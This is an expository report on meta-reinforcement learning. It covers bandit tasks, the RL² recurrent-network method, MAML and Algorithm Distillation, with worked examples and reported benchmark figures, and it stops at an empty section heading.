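# Meta-reinforcement learning and the internal models of agents that adapt across tasks

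## Tasks, rewards and the two levels of learning

Meta-reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn how to learn from reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, to do one task well by trial and error. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind quickly. In the best-known versions, the agent is a neural network whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) stay fixed while it adapts to the new task. Most of the literature dates from after 2016, and neuroscientists have since adopted the idea as a possible explanation of learning in the brain.

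The practical motive for meta-reinforcement learning was to make agents learn faster. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, pointed out that the leading systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of unbroken play to master a single Atari game, while the human player in the same comparison needed two hours. They attributed the gap to the lack of a good prior, since the systems, unlike the human, started every game from scratch.

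### Learning from reward

A toy problem from *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. An agent moves on a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge. It starts in the lower left corner, and the goal is nine squares to the right, on the far side of the cliff. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for falling off the cliff and loses 1 for any other step. The run ends when the agent falls or reaches the goal. The best route goes up one square, along the cliff edge and down to the goal, which takes eleven moves and earns a total of 40 points.

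The square the agent stands on is the *state*. Each move is an *action*, and the points it brings are the *reward*. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and an *episode* is one run from a start state to the end. The *return* of an episode adds up its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the best route on the grid has a return of 40. With γ = 0.9, its return is only about 10.9, because the 50 points come at the end. Jensen notes that the discount can be interpreted as a constant probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends at any step. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

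A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the formal description of such a problem. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the distribution of start states, the reward function, the discount factor and the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. From here on, a *task* is one environment of this kind, with fixed rules and rewards.

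Often an agent's observation carries only some of the relevant information about the state, and the process is then called *partially observable*. A robot in a kitchen, for example, cannot see the pots inside the cupboards. A policy that uses only the latest observation can do badly in such a process. The best policy has to depend on the history, or on a summary of it that keeps everything relevant. An agent in an unfamiliar task has the same problem even when it can see all its surroundings, because it does not know the rules. Beck and colleagues therefore treat the task's identity as a hidden part of the state. They also include the previous action and reward in the observation, because these give the agent evidence about the rules.

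The agent therefore needs memory, which recurrent networks and transformers provide in different ways. A *recurrent network* carries a fixed-size set of activations, called the *hidden state*. At each time step, it combines the hidden state with the new input to produce the next hidden state, and any information dropped in this update is lost. A *transformer* takes a stretch of past steps as its input, called the *context*. At each new step, it computes a weight for every step in the context and combines their contents according to those weights, an operation called *attention*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which one context entry may contain a state, an action, the reward and the state that followed. A transformer does not have to compress its past into one summary, but it loses steps that fall outside its context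 window unless something else preserves them.

### Stored values and simulated futures

There are two broad ways to turn experience into choices. A *model-free* agent stores values, which are estimates of the return it can expect from a state or from an action in a state, and it picks the action with the best stored value. It corrects the estimates as it goes. If V(s) is the stored value of a state, then after each step the agent moves V(s_t) a little in the direction of the *prediction error*:

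$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The error is positive when a step goes better than the old estimate predicted and negative when it goes worse. On the cliff grid, the first large positive error occurs at the goal. Over many episodes, the errors spread back to the squares that lead there, until the whole route has reasonable value estimates.

A *model-based* agent has a *world model*, a representation that predicts what will follow from an action in a given state. It simulates the consequences of different actions before choosing one. In Jensen's simulations, the planning agent needed fewer episodes than a model-free one to find a good route, but much more computing time per episode. When Jensen moved the goal after 40 episodes to a square straight above the start, the planning agent changed its route rapidly, while an agent relying on old state values had no quick way to revise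 them. Jensen made this easier for the planner by giving it the new rewards directly, so the test shows how fast an agent can use such knowledge, but not how fast it would discover the change by itself.

### Exploration, bandits and regret

An agent that always takes the action it rates highest may never learn that another is better, but one that keeps trying alternatives wastes time on bad ones. Jensen's grids illustrate both problems. In a grid with a 20-point goal and a 50-point goal, occasional random moves could make the agent more likely to find the 50-point goal. On the cliff grid, which has only one goal, the same randomness mostly sent the agent over the edge.

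The *multi-armed bandit* strips this problem down to almost nothing. The agent faces several levers, or arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the agent does not know. There are no states to move between. On every turn it pulls one arm and sees whether that arm pays, and it tries to collect as much as it can in a fixed number of pulls. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, score performance by *cumulative regret*, the expected reward that an agent gives up by not pulling the best arm every time:

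$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

In this formula, μ* is the expected reward of the best arm and μ with subscript a_t is that of the arm pulled at turn t. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and both otherwise give 0. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so an agent that picks at random has an expected regret of 25 after 100 pulls. If an agent learns which arm is better, its regret grows more slowly over time.

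How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has. Duan and colleagues tested several hand-designed strategies on bandits with 50 arms, drawing each arm's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 500 pulls, an agent that knew the best arm in advance would collect about 490 points on average. A greedy strategy, which always pulls the arm with the best record so far, collected 402.8. UCB1, which adds a bonus to the score of arms it has rarely tried, collected 457.6, reducing the shortfall from 490, known as regret, by more than half. With only ten pulls, the advantage nearly disappeared. Greedy scored 6.5 and UCB1 scored 6.6, even though the researchers had tuned UCB1's bonus for each setting. Thompson sampling uses the results so far to draw a plausible payout probability for each arm, then pulls the arm with the highest draw, regardless of how few pulls remain.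 Over ten pulls it scored 5.2, barely better than the 5.1 from choosing at random.

A strategy that works well for one kind of bandit and one length of play can thus work poorly for another. A person could work out a good strategy for each case by hand, but meta-reinforcement learning uses training instead.

### Two loops

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game whose track varies in slipperiness. Each degree of slipperiness changes what steering and braking do, and so defines a slightly different MDP, while the available actions, the possible states and the reward for finishing stay the same. The *task distribution*, written p(M), is the collection of these tasks together with the probability of meeting each. Some knowledge, such as how to read the screen and how to take a bend, applies to every task, but the driver has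 to find out how slippery the current track is while driving.

Training runs on two levels. The *outer loop* draws a task from the distribution, lets the agent play it for a number of episodes, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward the agent earns over them. It then clears the agent's memory and repeats with another task. The *inner loop* is the adaptation within a single task, where the agent uses its experience so far to improve its policy. A *lifetime* is all the episodes an agent plays in one task before its memory is cleared. Running the outer loop over many tasks is called *meta-training*.

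Beck and colleagues write the goal of the outer loop as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{\tau \in D_{K:H}} G(\tau)\right]\right]$$

where θ stands for what the outer loop learns, D for the data of one lifetime, τ for an episode, H for the length of the lifetime in episodes, and K for the number of opening episodes that do not count. The choice of K shapes the behaviour that training produces. If K is zero, every mistake costs something and the agent has to explore while it earns. A few free episodes at the start allow it to take more risks. The formula also makes the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning plain: a poor first episode is a good investment if it raises the returns of the later ones enough. The policy with the highest expected reward under this kind of uncertainty is called *Bayes-optimal*.

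In Duan and colleagues' RL², the outer loop sets the weights of a recurrent network and the inner loop changes only the network's hidden state, which carries over between episodes and is reset at the end of the lifetime. A transformer can use its context in the same way. Moeini and colleagues survey this behaviour as *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which an agent improves within a task by using experience held in the network's input or memory while the weights stay fixed. It is recognisable by a rise in performance as the agent gathers more experience of the task. Other methods change some weights in the inner loop, so meta-reinforcement learning does not require fixed weights.

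Terminology varies between papers. Duan and colleagues call a whole lifetime a "trial". Wang and colleagues call it an "episode" and, in their bandit experiments, use "trial" for a single pull. The Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) deliberately reversed Duan's usage in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, saying that their own fits the literature on human behaviour better.

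| Source | All the time spent in one task | A unit within that time |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | trial | episode (one run) |
| Wang and colleagues, bandits | episode | trial (one choice) |
| Adaptive Agents Team | episode | trial (one run) |
| Beck and colleagues | lifetime or trial | episode (one run) |

"Lifetime" is the safest of these terms, and this report uses it below even where a paper uses a different one.

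### Older roots and close relatives

Learning to learn is much older than the work of 2016. It was the subject of Schmidhuber's (1987) diploma thesis in Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*. Schmidhuber argued that a small number of algorithms could not capture the essence of learning, and that a learner needed a large stock of strategies that depend on context and build on what it already knows. Early meta-learning systems relied on evolutionary search, which restricted them to small models. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, overcame that limit by training recurrent networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error. At each step, their network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. The function linking inputs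 to answers changed between training sequences but always came from the same family. With training, the network learned each new function faster, and eventually it could do so with frozen weights. The remaining step was to replace correct answers with rewards. A reward measures how well an agent's action turned out but doesn't identify the best action, so the agent also has to explore.

Like meta-reinforcement learning, *multi-task* reinforcement learning trains an agent on a collection of MDPs, but it gives the agent a description of the task it is in. The racing agent would get a reading of how slippery the track is, so it would not need to test the brakes. Beck and colleagues regard this as generally the easier problem, except when the description is an arbitrary label. A new label gives the agent no information about the track, whereas an agent that learns from experience can still drive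 a few metres and find out how slippery it is.

*Transfer learning* reuses what an agent learned in one setting as a starting point for another. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that must work in a stranger's kitchen. An engineer could train it in one kitchen and then continue its training in the new one. That may help, but the first round of training isn't designed to prepare the robot for the second. Meta-training would put it through many kitchens and reward it for how well it adapts to each, including how well it searches the cupboards. This requires much more training data at the start, and the robot may learn a way of adapting that works in the training kitchens but fails elsewhere. Meta-training is worthwhile when the agent must adapt often, or when trial and error in the real setting is expensive or dangerous.

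### Three things an agent might represent

An agent that adapts could have internal models of several different things. The racing agent might track which task it is in, for example by estimating how slippery the track probably is from the skids so far. A *belief state* is a summary of experience that holds everything relevant to that question. The agent might also have a world model, which would predict where the car will end up if it brakes now. It might also have a *self-model*, a representation it uses of its own body, abilities, internal states or future behaviour, such as an estimate of how reliably it takes a bend at speed. An agent can have one of these without the others, and good driving alone does not show that it has any of them in explicit form. Even for the belief about the task, which is the easiest to argue for, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026)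 claims only that a successful policy must carry out some computation with the same effect.

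## How a recurrent network learns to learn from reward

Two groups published the same basic method in 2016. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called it RL² because it uses slow reinforcement learning to produce fast reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning and noted that the RL² work had appeared while they were finishing their own. Both groups trained a recurrent network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without writing a learning rule for the inner loop. They set up the network's inputs, memory and reward so that it would receive more reward if it adapted to each task.

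### Inside one lifetime

A lifetime in RL² starts with a newly drawn task and a blank hidden state. At every step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It combines these with the old hidden state to produce a new one, which determines the probabilities of the next action:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

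Here h is the hidden state, d is the flag and θ is the weights. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to a start state but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it found out in the first episode during the second.

The unusual input is the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the network usually doesn't receive it. Here the reward is used to adjust the weights and is also given to the network as an input. Once training is over and the weights stop changing, a reward can affect the agent's behaviour only through this input. The flag is included because the agent's sudden return to the start could otherwise look like a consequence of its last action.

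Both groups used recurrent networks with *gates*, which are learned controls over how much of the old hidden state is kept at each update. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that cleared part of the hidden state after every episode, but found no improvement. The basic design has lasted. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) treats a recurrent policy as the default choice when an agent has to infer its task while acting.

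### What the outer loop maximises

RL² counts the reward of every episode in a lifetime, with no free ones at the start, so its lifetime objective is a single sum over steps:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

L is the number of steps in the lifetime, and t counts those steps across all episodes without resetting.

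For the outer loop, both groups used *policy gradient* algorithms, which make an action more probable when the rewards after it are better than expected. Suppose the network happens to repeat an action that was just rewarded, and the rewards over the rest of the lifetime are better than expected. The algorithm makes that choice more probable for that hidden state. But the hidden state depends on earlier inputs and the same weights, so the algorithm also adjusts how the network handles earlier steps, which changes what it stores. Over many tasks, the network learns both what to remember and how to act on it.

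Recent work has applied the same objective to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used separate discounts for steps within an episode and for later episodes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau_1) + \kappa\, G(\tau_2) + \kappa^{2}\, G(\tau_3)\right]$$

Here G(τ_n) is the discounted return of episode n, and κ, between 0 and 1, discounts later episodes. A small κ favours solving the problem at once, and a larger one favours exploring first. The agent, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had up to three attempts at a task. After each failure it wrote a reflection on what went wrong, and its context, which held the reflections and the record of past attempts, took the place of the hidden state. With the same number of training episodes, its success rate exceeded that of a model trained on separate episodes by 11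 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. *MAGE* (2026), another method for language-model agents, also sums reward over the whole lifetime.

### Two levers and ten pulls

A very small task is enough to show what each part of the method contributes. The agent has two levers and gets ten pulls before a new task begins. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other never gives a reward, and each is equally likely to be the good one.

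A policy without memory must choose between the levers with the same probabilities on every pull. If it pulls the left lever with probability q, its chance of a payout is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for any q, so its expected total over ten pulls is 5. A policy that remembers its first result can keep pulling the same lever if it paid and switch if it did not. Its expected payout is 0.5 on the first pull and 1 on each of the other nine, for an expected total of 9.5. No policy can do better, because the first pull is always a guess.

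Variation between tasks forces the agent to adapt. If the left lever were the good one in every task, the outer loop could build "pull left" into the weights. The agent would then earn 10 without any memory, but nothing if someone swapped the levers. When the good lever varies, no fixed choice can earn more than 5 on average, so training can raise the reward further only by making the agent's choices depend on the results of its earlier pulls.

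Tasks also have to last long enough for the agent to use what it learns. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested this with a transformer on three-armed bandits. They scaled its score so that 0 matched random choice and 1 matched an agent that knew the best arm. After each episode, the payout probabilities had a fixed chance of changing, which set the average length of a task. The transformer scored 0.70 when tasks lasted an average of 30 episodes, 0.33 when they lasted an average of three, and 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from random choice, when every episode brought a new task.

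Memory is just as necessary, but the two-lever task needs very little of it. The network's inputs include its last action and reward, which are enough to identify the good lever. Its expected reward would therefore still be 9.5 if its hidden state were cleared after every pull, and would fall to 5 only if it lost those inputs as well. Levers that give a reward only some of the time require a longer record. Rentschler and Roberts shortened the transformer's context window, which holds its record of the past, and the score stayed above 0.5 down to a window of 64 tokens. At 32 tokens it fell to −0.05. A longer window did not always raise the score, since a window of 256 tokens did at least as well as one of 1,024.

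Without the reward as an input, the network could remember which levers it had pulled but not what rewards they had produced, and its expected reward would again be 5. When Wang and colleagues removed this input in their own bandit tasks, the agents performed at chance, even on the easiest version, although the outer loop still used the reward to train them. The last action also matters as an input, because a reward is useful only if the network can link it to the lever that produced it. But if the network always starts with the left lever, the reward alone is enough here.

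Failing to clear the memory between tasks would do little harm in this example. An agent that started with the previous task's good lever would be right half the time and would otherwise discover its mistake after one pull, so its expected reward would still be 9.5. If the levers paid 75 and 25 per cent of the time, the agent could keep relying on the outdated memory for much longer.

The lifetime objective isn't strictly necessary here either. An agent trained to maximise only its next reward would guess first and then follow the evidence, because guessing provides the information without giving up any reward. Rentschler and Roberts found something similar on bandits, where the score hardly changed when they gave rewards from later episodes no weight in training. On a grid where the agent had to find a route to a goal, however, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. They attribute the bandit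 result to the transformer's value estimates, which vary with its context in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, but they concede that they have no theory to support this. Bandits are also a weak test of the objective, since every pull reveals something about an arm, whatever the reason for it.

An agent can sometimes get more total reward by giving up immediate reward for information. Wang and colleagues built a task like this with eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm gave 5. On the first pull, this informative arm is worth 0.55 on average, while any other arm is worth 1.4. An agent that maximized only its next reward would never pull it. But an agent that pulls it first can collect 5 on each of the other four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying ordinary arms until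 one gives 5, and then staying with it, yields an expected total of 11. The trained network learned to pull the informative arm once and then go straight to the best arm. Thompson sampling and UCB1 did not use the information from that arm.

### How well RL² performed

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on the same bandits as the hand-designed strategies, with 5, 10 or 50 arms and lifetimes of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. The toughest comparison was with the *Gittins index*, a method that gives every arm a score based on its record and always pulls the arm with the highest. In theory it is Bayes-optimal for a bandit that goes on for ever with discounted rewards. The exact scores are hard to compute, so the researchers tried several approximations and used the best one for each setting. They averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits. Six of the nine settings give the pattern:

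| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² scored slightly higher than the Gittins index, at 83.5 against 82.8. The index isn't optimal in this setting because it assumes that play continues for ever, so it can go on exploring when too few pulls remain to benefit. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explains that a network trained on short lifetimes can learn to exploit sooner. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored well below the index, at 438.9 against 463.7. Its improvement over random choice was about 88 per cent of the index's, and even UCB1 did better than RL².

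In a bandit, the agent's choices never change its situation, so Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on random Markov decision processes. Each had ten states and five actions, with random average rewards and random probabilities of moving from one state to another. An episode lasted ten steps. Over ten episodes, RL² collected 156.2 in reward, while the best hand-designed algorithm collected 150.2. At 50 episodes its lead had shrunk, with 936.1 against 930.7, and by 75 it was behind. At 100 episodes RL² collected 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed algorithm 1,973.9.

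Ten episodes give an agent only 100 steps to learn about 50 combinations of state and action, which is too little data to build a reliable model of the task. RL² could learn when to stop exploring and use what it had found, because the outer loop had trained it on lifetimes of exactly that length. The hand-designed algorithms did better when they had time to explore thoroughly.

The third test was closer to the problems that had made deep reinforcement learning famous. The agent saw a maze through a first-person camera and had to find a target. It had two episodes in each maze, with the walls and the target in the same places. The researchers trained it on 1,000 mazes and tested it on 1,000 separately generated ones. In small mazes, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8.

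These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Over three more episodes in the small mazes, it took slightly more steps per episode, between 42.6 and 43.9. In the larger mazes, the second episode was longer than the first in more than a quarter of cases.

### Why RL² fell short on long lifetimes

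The recurrent network might have done poorly with 50 arms and 500 pulls because it couldn't carry out a better strategy, or because the outer loop failed to find one. To test which was true, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same kind of network to copy recorded choices made by the Gittins method. On new bandits, the trained network performed as well as the Gittins method. This showed that the network could carry out the better strategy, so the researchers concluded that the bottleneck was the outer loop's reinforcement learning algorithm.

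Supervised learning is much easier here because the network is given the right answer at every pull. In reinforcement learning, the effect of an exploratory choice has to be inferred from a noisy total that may include hundreds of later pulls. The discount may have added to the difficulty. RL² trained on bandits with γ = 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 pulls away to 0.37 of its value and one 500 pulls away to less than 0.01, while the test added up all rewards at full value.

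But the test doesn't rule out the network as part of the problem. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* kept the same outer-loop algorithm and replaced the recurrent network with SNAIL, which uses attention to look back at individual past steps. With 50 arms and 500 pulls the gain was small, from 438.9 to 442.6. With 1,000 pulls it was larger, from 847.4 to 889.8, though the Gittins index still reached 944.1. In the larger mazes, the average second run took 105.9 steps with SNAIL and 150.6 with the recurrent network. So a recurrent network may be able to carry out a good strategy but still be poor at learning one by trial and error. Changing the outer loop also helps. Hoppmann and Scholz report in their survey that RL² performs better with PPO, a more recent policy gradient algorithm, than with the one Duan's group used. They also cite later studies of simulated walking and robot manipulation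 in which RL² improved a little early in training and then almost stopped improving.

### How the training tasks shape the strategy

Most of Duan's tasks had little structure for a network to exploit, since knowing one arm of a bandit revealed nothing about the others. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with regularities, but they began with two independent arms for comparison. Each arm's payout probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each lifetime lasted 100 pulls. Their network had only 48 recurrent units. After 20,000 training lifetimes, they froze the weights and tested the agent on new bandits. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, the agent had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB1 but higher than the Gittins index.

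They then linked the arms, so that if one paid with probability p, the other paid with probability 1 − p. Suppose an agent knows that one arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. After three payouts in a row on the left arm, the left arm is 27 times as likely as the right to be the better one. The agent doesn't need to try the right arm, because each pull of either arm gives information about both. With independent arms, the same three payouts leave a one-in-five chance that the right arm is better, and the agent can only find out by pulling it.

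The networks learned this difference from the training tasks. On linked arms, agents trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than agents trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, presumably because they still relied on a link between the arms. The difficulty of the training tasks also mattered. Agents trained on easy tasks, with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, did well on hard ones, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but agents trained only on hard tasks adapted relatively poorly to easy ones.

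Another experiment let the payout probabilities change during a lifetime, slowly in some lifetimes and quickly in others, without telling the agent which kind it was in. A standard way to track a changing payout is the *Rescorla–Wagner rule* from psychology:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

V is the estimated payout, r is the latest reward and α is the learning rate. A high α suits a fast-changing arm because it gives more weight to recent results, but it makes the estimate jumpy when the arm is stable. The network had lower regret than a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best single α. To find out how, the researchers fitted the rule to the network's choices in blocks of ten lifetimes. The fit was better when α could differ between blocks, and the estimated α was higher where payouts changed quickly. Letting α vary did not improve the fit to the choices of a learner whose α was fixed,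 so the effect was not just an artifact of the method. The rule still only approximated what the network did, and adding a term for occasional choices unrelated to estimated value improved the fit further.

### Learning without changing weights

After training, the policy is a fixed function that takes the history of a lifetime and returns the probabilities of the next action. A sceptic could say that the agent therefore learns nothing during a test and only carries out a complicated plan that the outer loop produced in advance.

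A fixed function from past pulls and payouts to the next pull can still be a learning algorithm. UCB1 is such a function, and so is the Rescorla–Wagner rule once it has a starting estimate and a way to turn estimates into choices. Both are learning algorithms because they keep a few numbers about the task, update them with each result and choose better as the numbers improve. The network's hidden state can serve the same purpose as those numbers, with the frozen weights setting the update rule. Wang and colleagues claim that one reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights, and the activity of the network comes to implement another. The learned algorithm can be very different from the one that produced it. Theirs adjusted its learning rate to the task in a few dozen pulls, whereas the outer loop had made small changes over thousands of lifetimes. They saw further differences in a two-step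 decision task, where the choices resembled planning, and in a version of Harry Harlow's learning experiments with monkeys, where the network needed only one trial to learn which of two new pictures brought a reward.

It is harder to tell how much an agent learns in a particular case. In the two-lever task, the agent needs to store only which lever is good, and it already has a plan for each answer. This is closer to recognising a task than to working out how to solve it. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* makes a similar point about simulated robots that have to find out in which direction or at what speed they should run. The tasks are so alike that the best strategy is to identify the current one within a few steps and then carry out behaviour already stored in the weights. This strategy is much less useful in Duan's random Markov decision processes, because every one is different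 and a network can't store a solution for each. The early lead of RL² over hand-designed algorithms on those tasks is therefore better evidence of a general learning procedure than its results on simple bandits.

Good scores alone aren't enough to identify that procedure. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) argues for a Bayesian interpretation, in which the hidden state tracks the evidence about the current task. The agent loses its hidden state when the lifetime ends, so it starts the next task with the same weights but no memory of earlier tasks, even if it has met that task before.

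## Other ways to build an agent that adapts

RL² stores what it learns about a task in the activity of a network whose weights stay fixed. An agent can also adapt by changing its weights, either by starting from weights that are easy to adjust or by using a learned update rule. A network that adapts without changing its weights can also learn to do so by imitating recorded behaviour, without any trial and error of its own during training.

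### Starting weights that are easy to adjust

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left the inner loop almost as it was. Their method, MAML, adapts to a new task by ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop learns only the weights from which the descent starts. Let L_i(θ) be the loss on task i, which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on it. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the expected return with its sign reversed. One inner step of size α produces the adapted weights

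$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

and the outer loop looks for the starting weights with the lowest total loss after that step:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta_i') = \min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

In each round of meta-training, the outer loop draws a batch of tasks and takes an inner step on each, starting from the same θ. It measures the loss of each task's adapted weights on fresh data, then moves θ in the direction that lowers the total loss across the batch.

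A example with a single weight θ and two tasks shows the arithmetic. The loss is (θ − c)²/2, with c = 1 in one task and c = −1 in the other, so the gradient is θ − c. At a starting weight of 0, the loss is 0.5 on either task. With a step size of 0.5, one step on the first task moves the weight to 0.5 and cuts the loss to 0.125. One step on the second task moves it to −0.5 instead, with the same loss. Starting at 1 would give a loss of 0 on the first task but 0.5 on the second after one step, for an average of 0.25 rather than 0.125.

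Here 0 is also the best compromise between the tasks, meaning the weight with the lowest total loss before any adaptation. A step of 0.5 halves the distance to either target from any starting point, which cuts each loss to a quarter, so the same starting point stays best. The best starting point and the best compromise can differ when a step helps some tasks more than others. Suppose the loss on the second task doubles, to (θ + 1)². The best compromise moves to −1/3, where the total loss is 1.33. But the gradient on the second task is twice as steep, so a step of 0.5 lands exactly on −1 from any starting point. The outer loop can therefore choose 1 as the starting point, where the first task needs no adaptation. The total loss from there is 4 before the inner step and 0 after it, whereas starting from the compromise leaves a loss of 0.22 after the step.

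Finn and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained networks to fit sine waves of varying height and phase. A network simply trained on all the waves had been given contradictory target values for the same input, and it could not adapt properly to a new wave from five points. The MAML network could adapt, even when all the points lay in one half of the input range. It filled in the other half, so its starting weights must have captured something about the shape the waves share.

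In reinforcement learning, the agent must gather its own data for each step. It plays several episodes with the starting weights, estimates a policy gradient from those episodes and takes the inner step. It then plays more episodes with the adapted weights, and the outer loop uses these to measure how well they perform. Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" that had to run at a certain speed or in a certain direction, which the agent could discover only from its rewards. The agents did well after two or three gradient steps. Ordinary training on all the tasks produced a much worse starting point, in some cases worse than random weights.

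Each of those gradient steps used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, or 40 episodes when the ant had to find its direction, so the agent needed 4,000 to 8,000 time steps of experience before its behaviour first changed. The outer loop must also compute how a change in the starting weights would alter the inner step, which requires second derivatives, but this was a smaller problem than the amount of experience needed. On an image recognition test with five classes and one example of each, a version that ignored the second derivatives reached 48.1 per cent accuracy, against 48.7 for the full method, and took considerably less computing time.

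Hoppmann and Scholz point out the more basic limit that a single starting point has to lie within a few steps of a good solution to every task, which is a strong assumption when the tasks differ widely. They also cite evidence that the early layers of a MAML network hardly change during adaptation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from features that already suit all the tasks, with only the later layers adjusting to the new task.

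Many applications nonetheless still use MAML because it is simple and works with little data, according to the same survey. The survey's examples include medicine and diagnosing faults in bearings. These seem to be mainly prediction problems, where the system does not have to explore, so they provide little evidence of how well MAML works for building agents. For autonomous driving, where a system must adapt almost immediately, Hoppmann and Scholz consider memory-based methods much more promising.

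### Copying an algorithm as it learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved its entire history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the stretch of history before it, by minimising

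$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where n numbers the tasks, h is the history so far and o is the current observation.

This formula does not reward success, but the recorded agent improves over time, so an accurate prediction of its next action has to account for how well it has been playing and how it is improving. In a new task, the transformer's own actions and rewards fill its context, and it continues the pattern of improvement while its weights stay fixed.

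This works only if the context is long enough to show some improvement. One of the test environments, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. The agent knows its own position and has 20 steps per episode. A record in which an agent misses the goal, stumbles on it and then goes back to it in later episodes shows how to search, whereas a record of an expert walking straight to the goal does not. When Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on expert records alone, it did poorly even on bandits.

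The same paper also compared Algorithm Distillation with RL² on bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. During training, rewards were more likely on odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time, and in the test the pattern reversed. Both methods adapted well to bandits like those in training, but Algorithm Distillation did better after the reversal. A likely reason is that RL² was trained to maximise reward, which encouraged it to prefer odd arms, while the algorithm that the transformer copied, a version of UCB, starts every bandit without a preference. This explanation is uncertain, because the recorded histories would also have contained more pulls of odd arms, so the transformer could have learned the same preference.

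This method requires a complete training run on every task before the transformer can start to learn. Long contexts also take a lot of computation, since the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context's length. However, Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer needed less experience to learn a task than the algorithm it had copied.

### Predicting the best action

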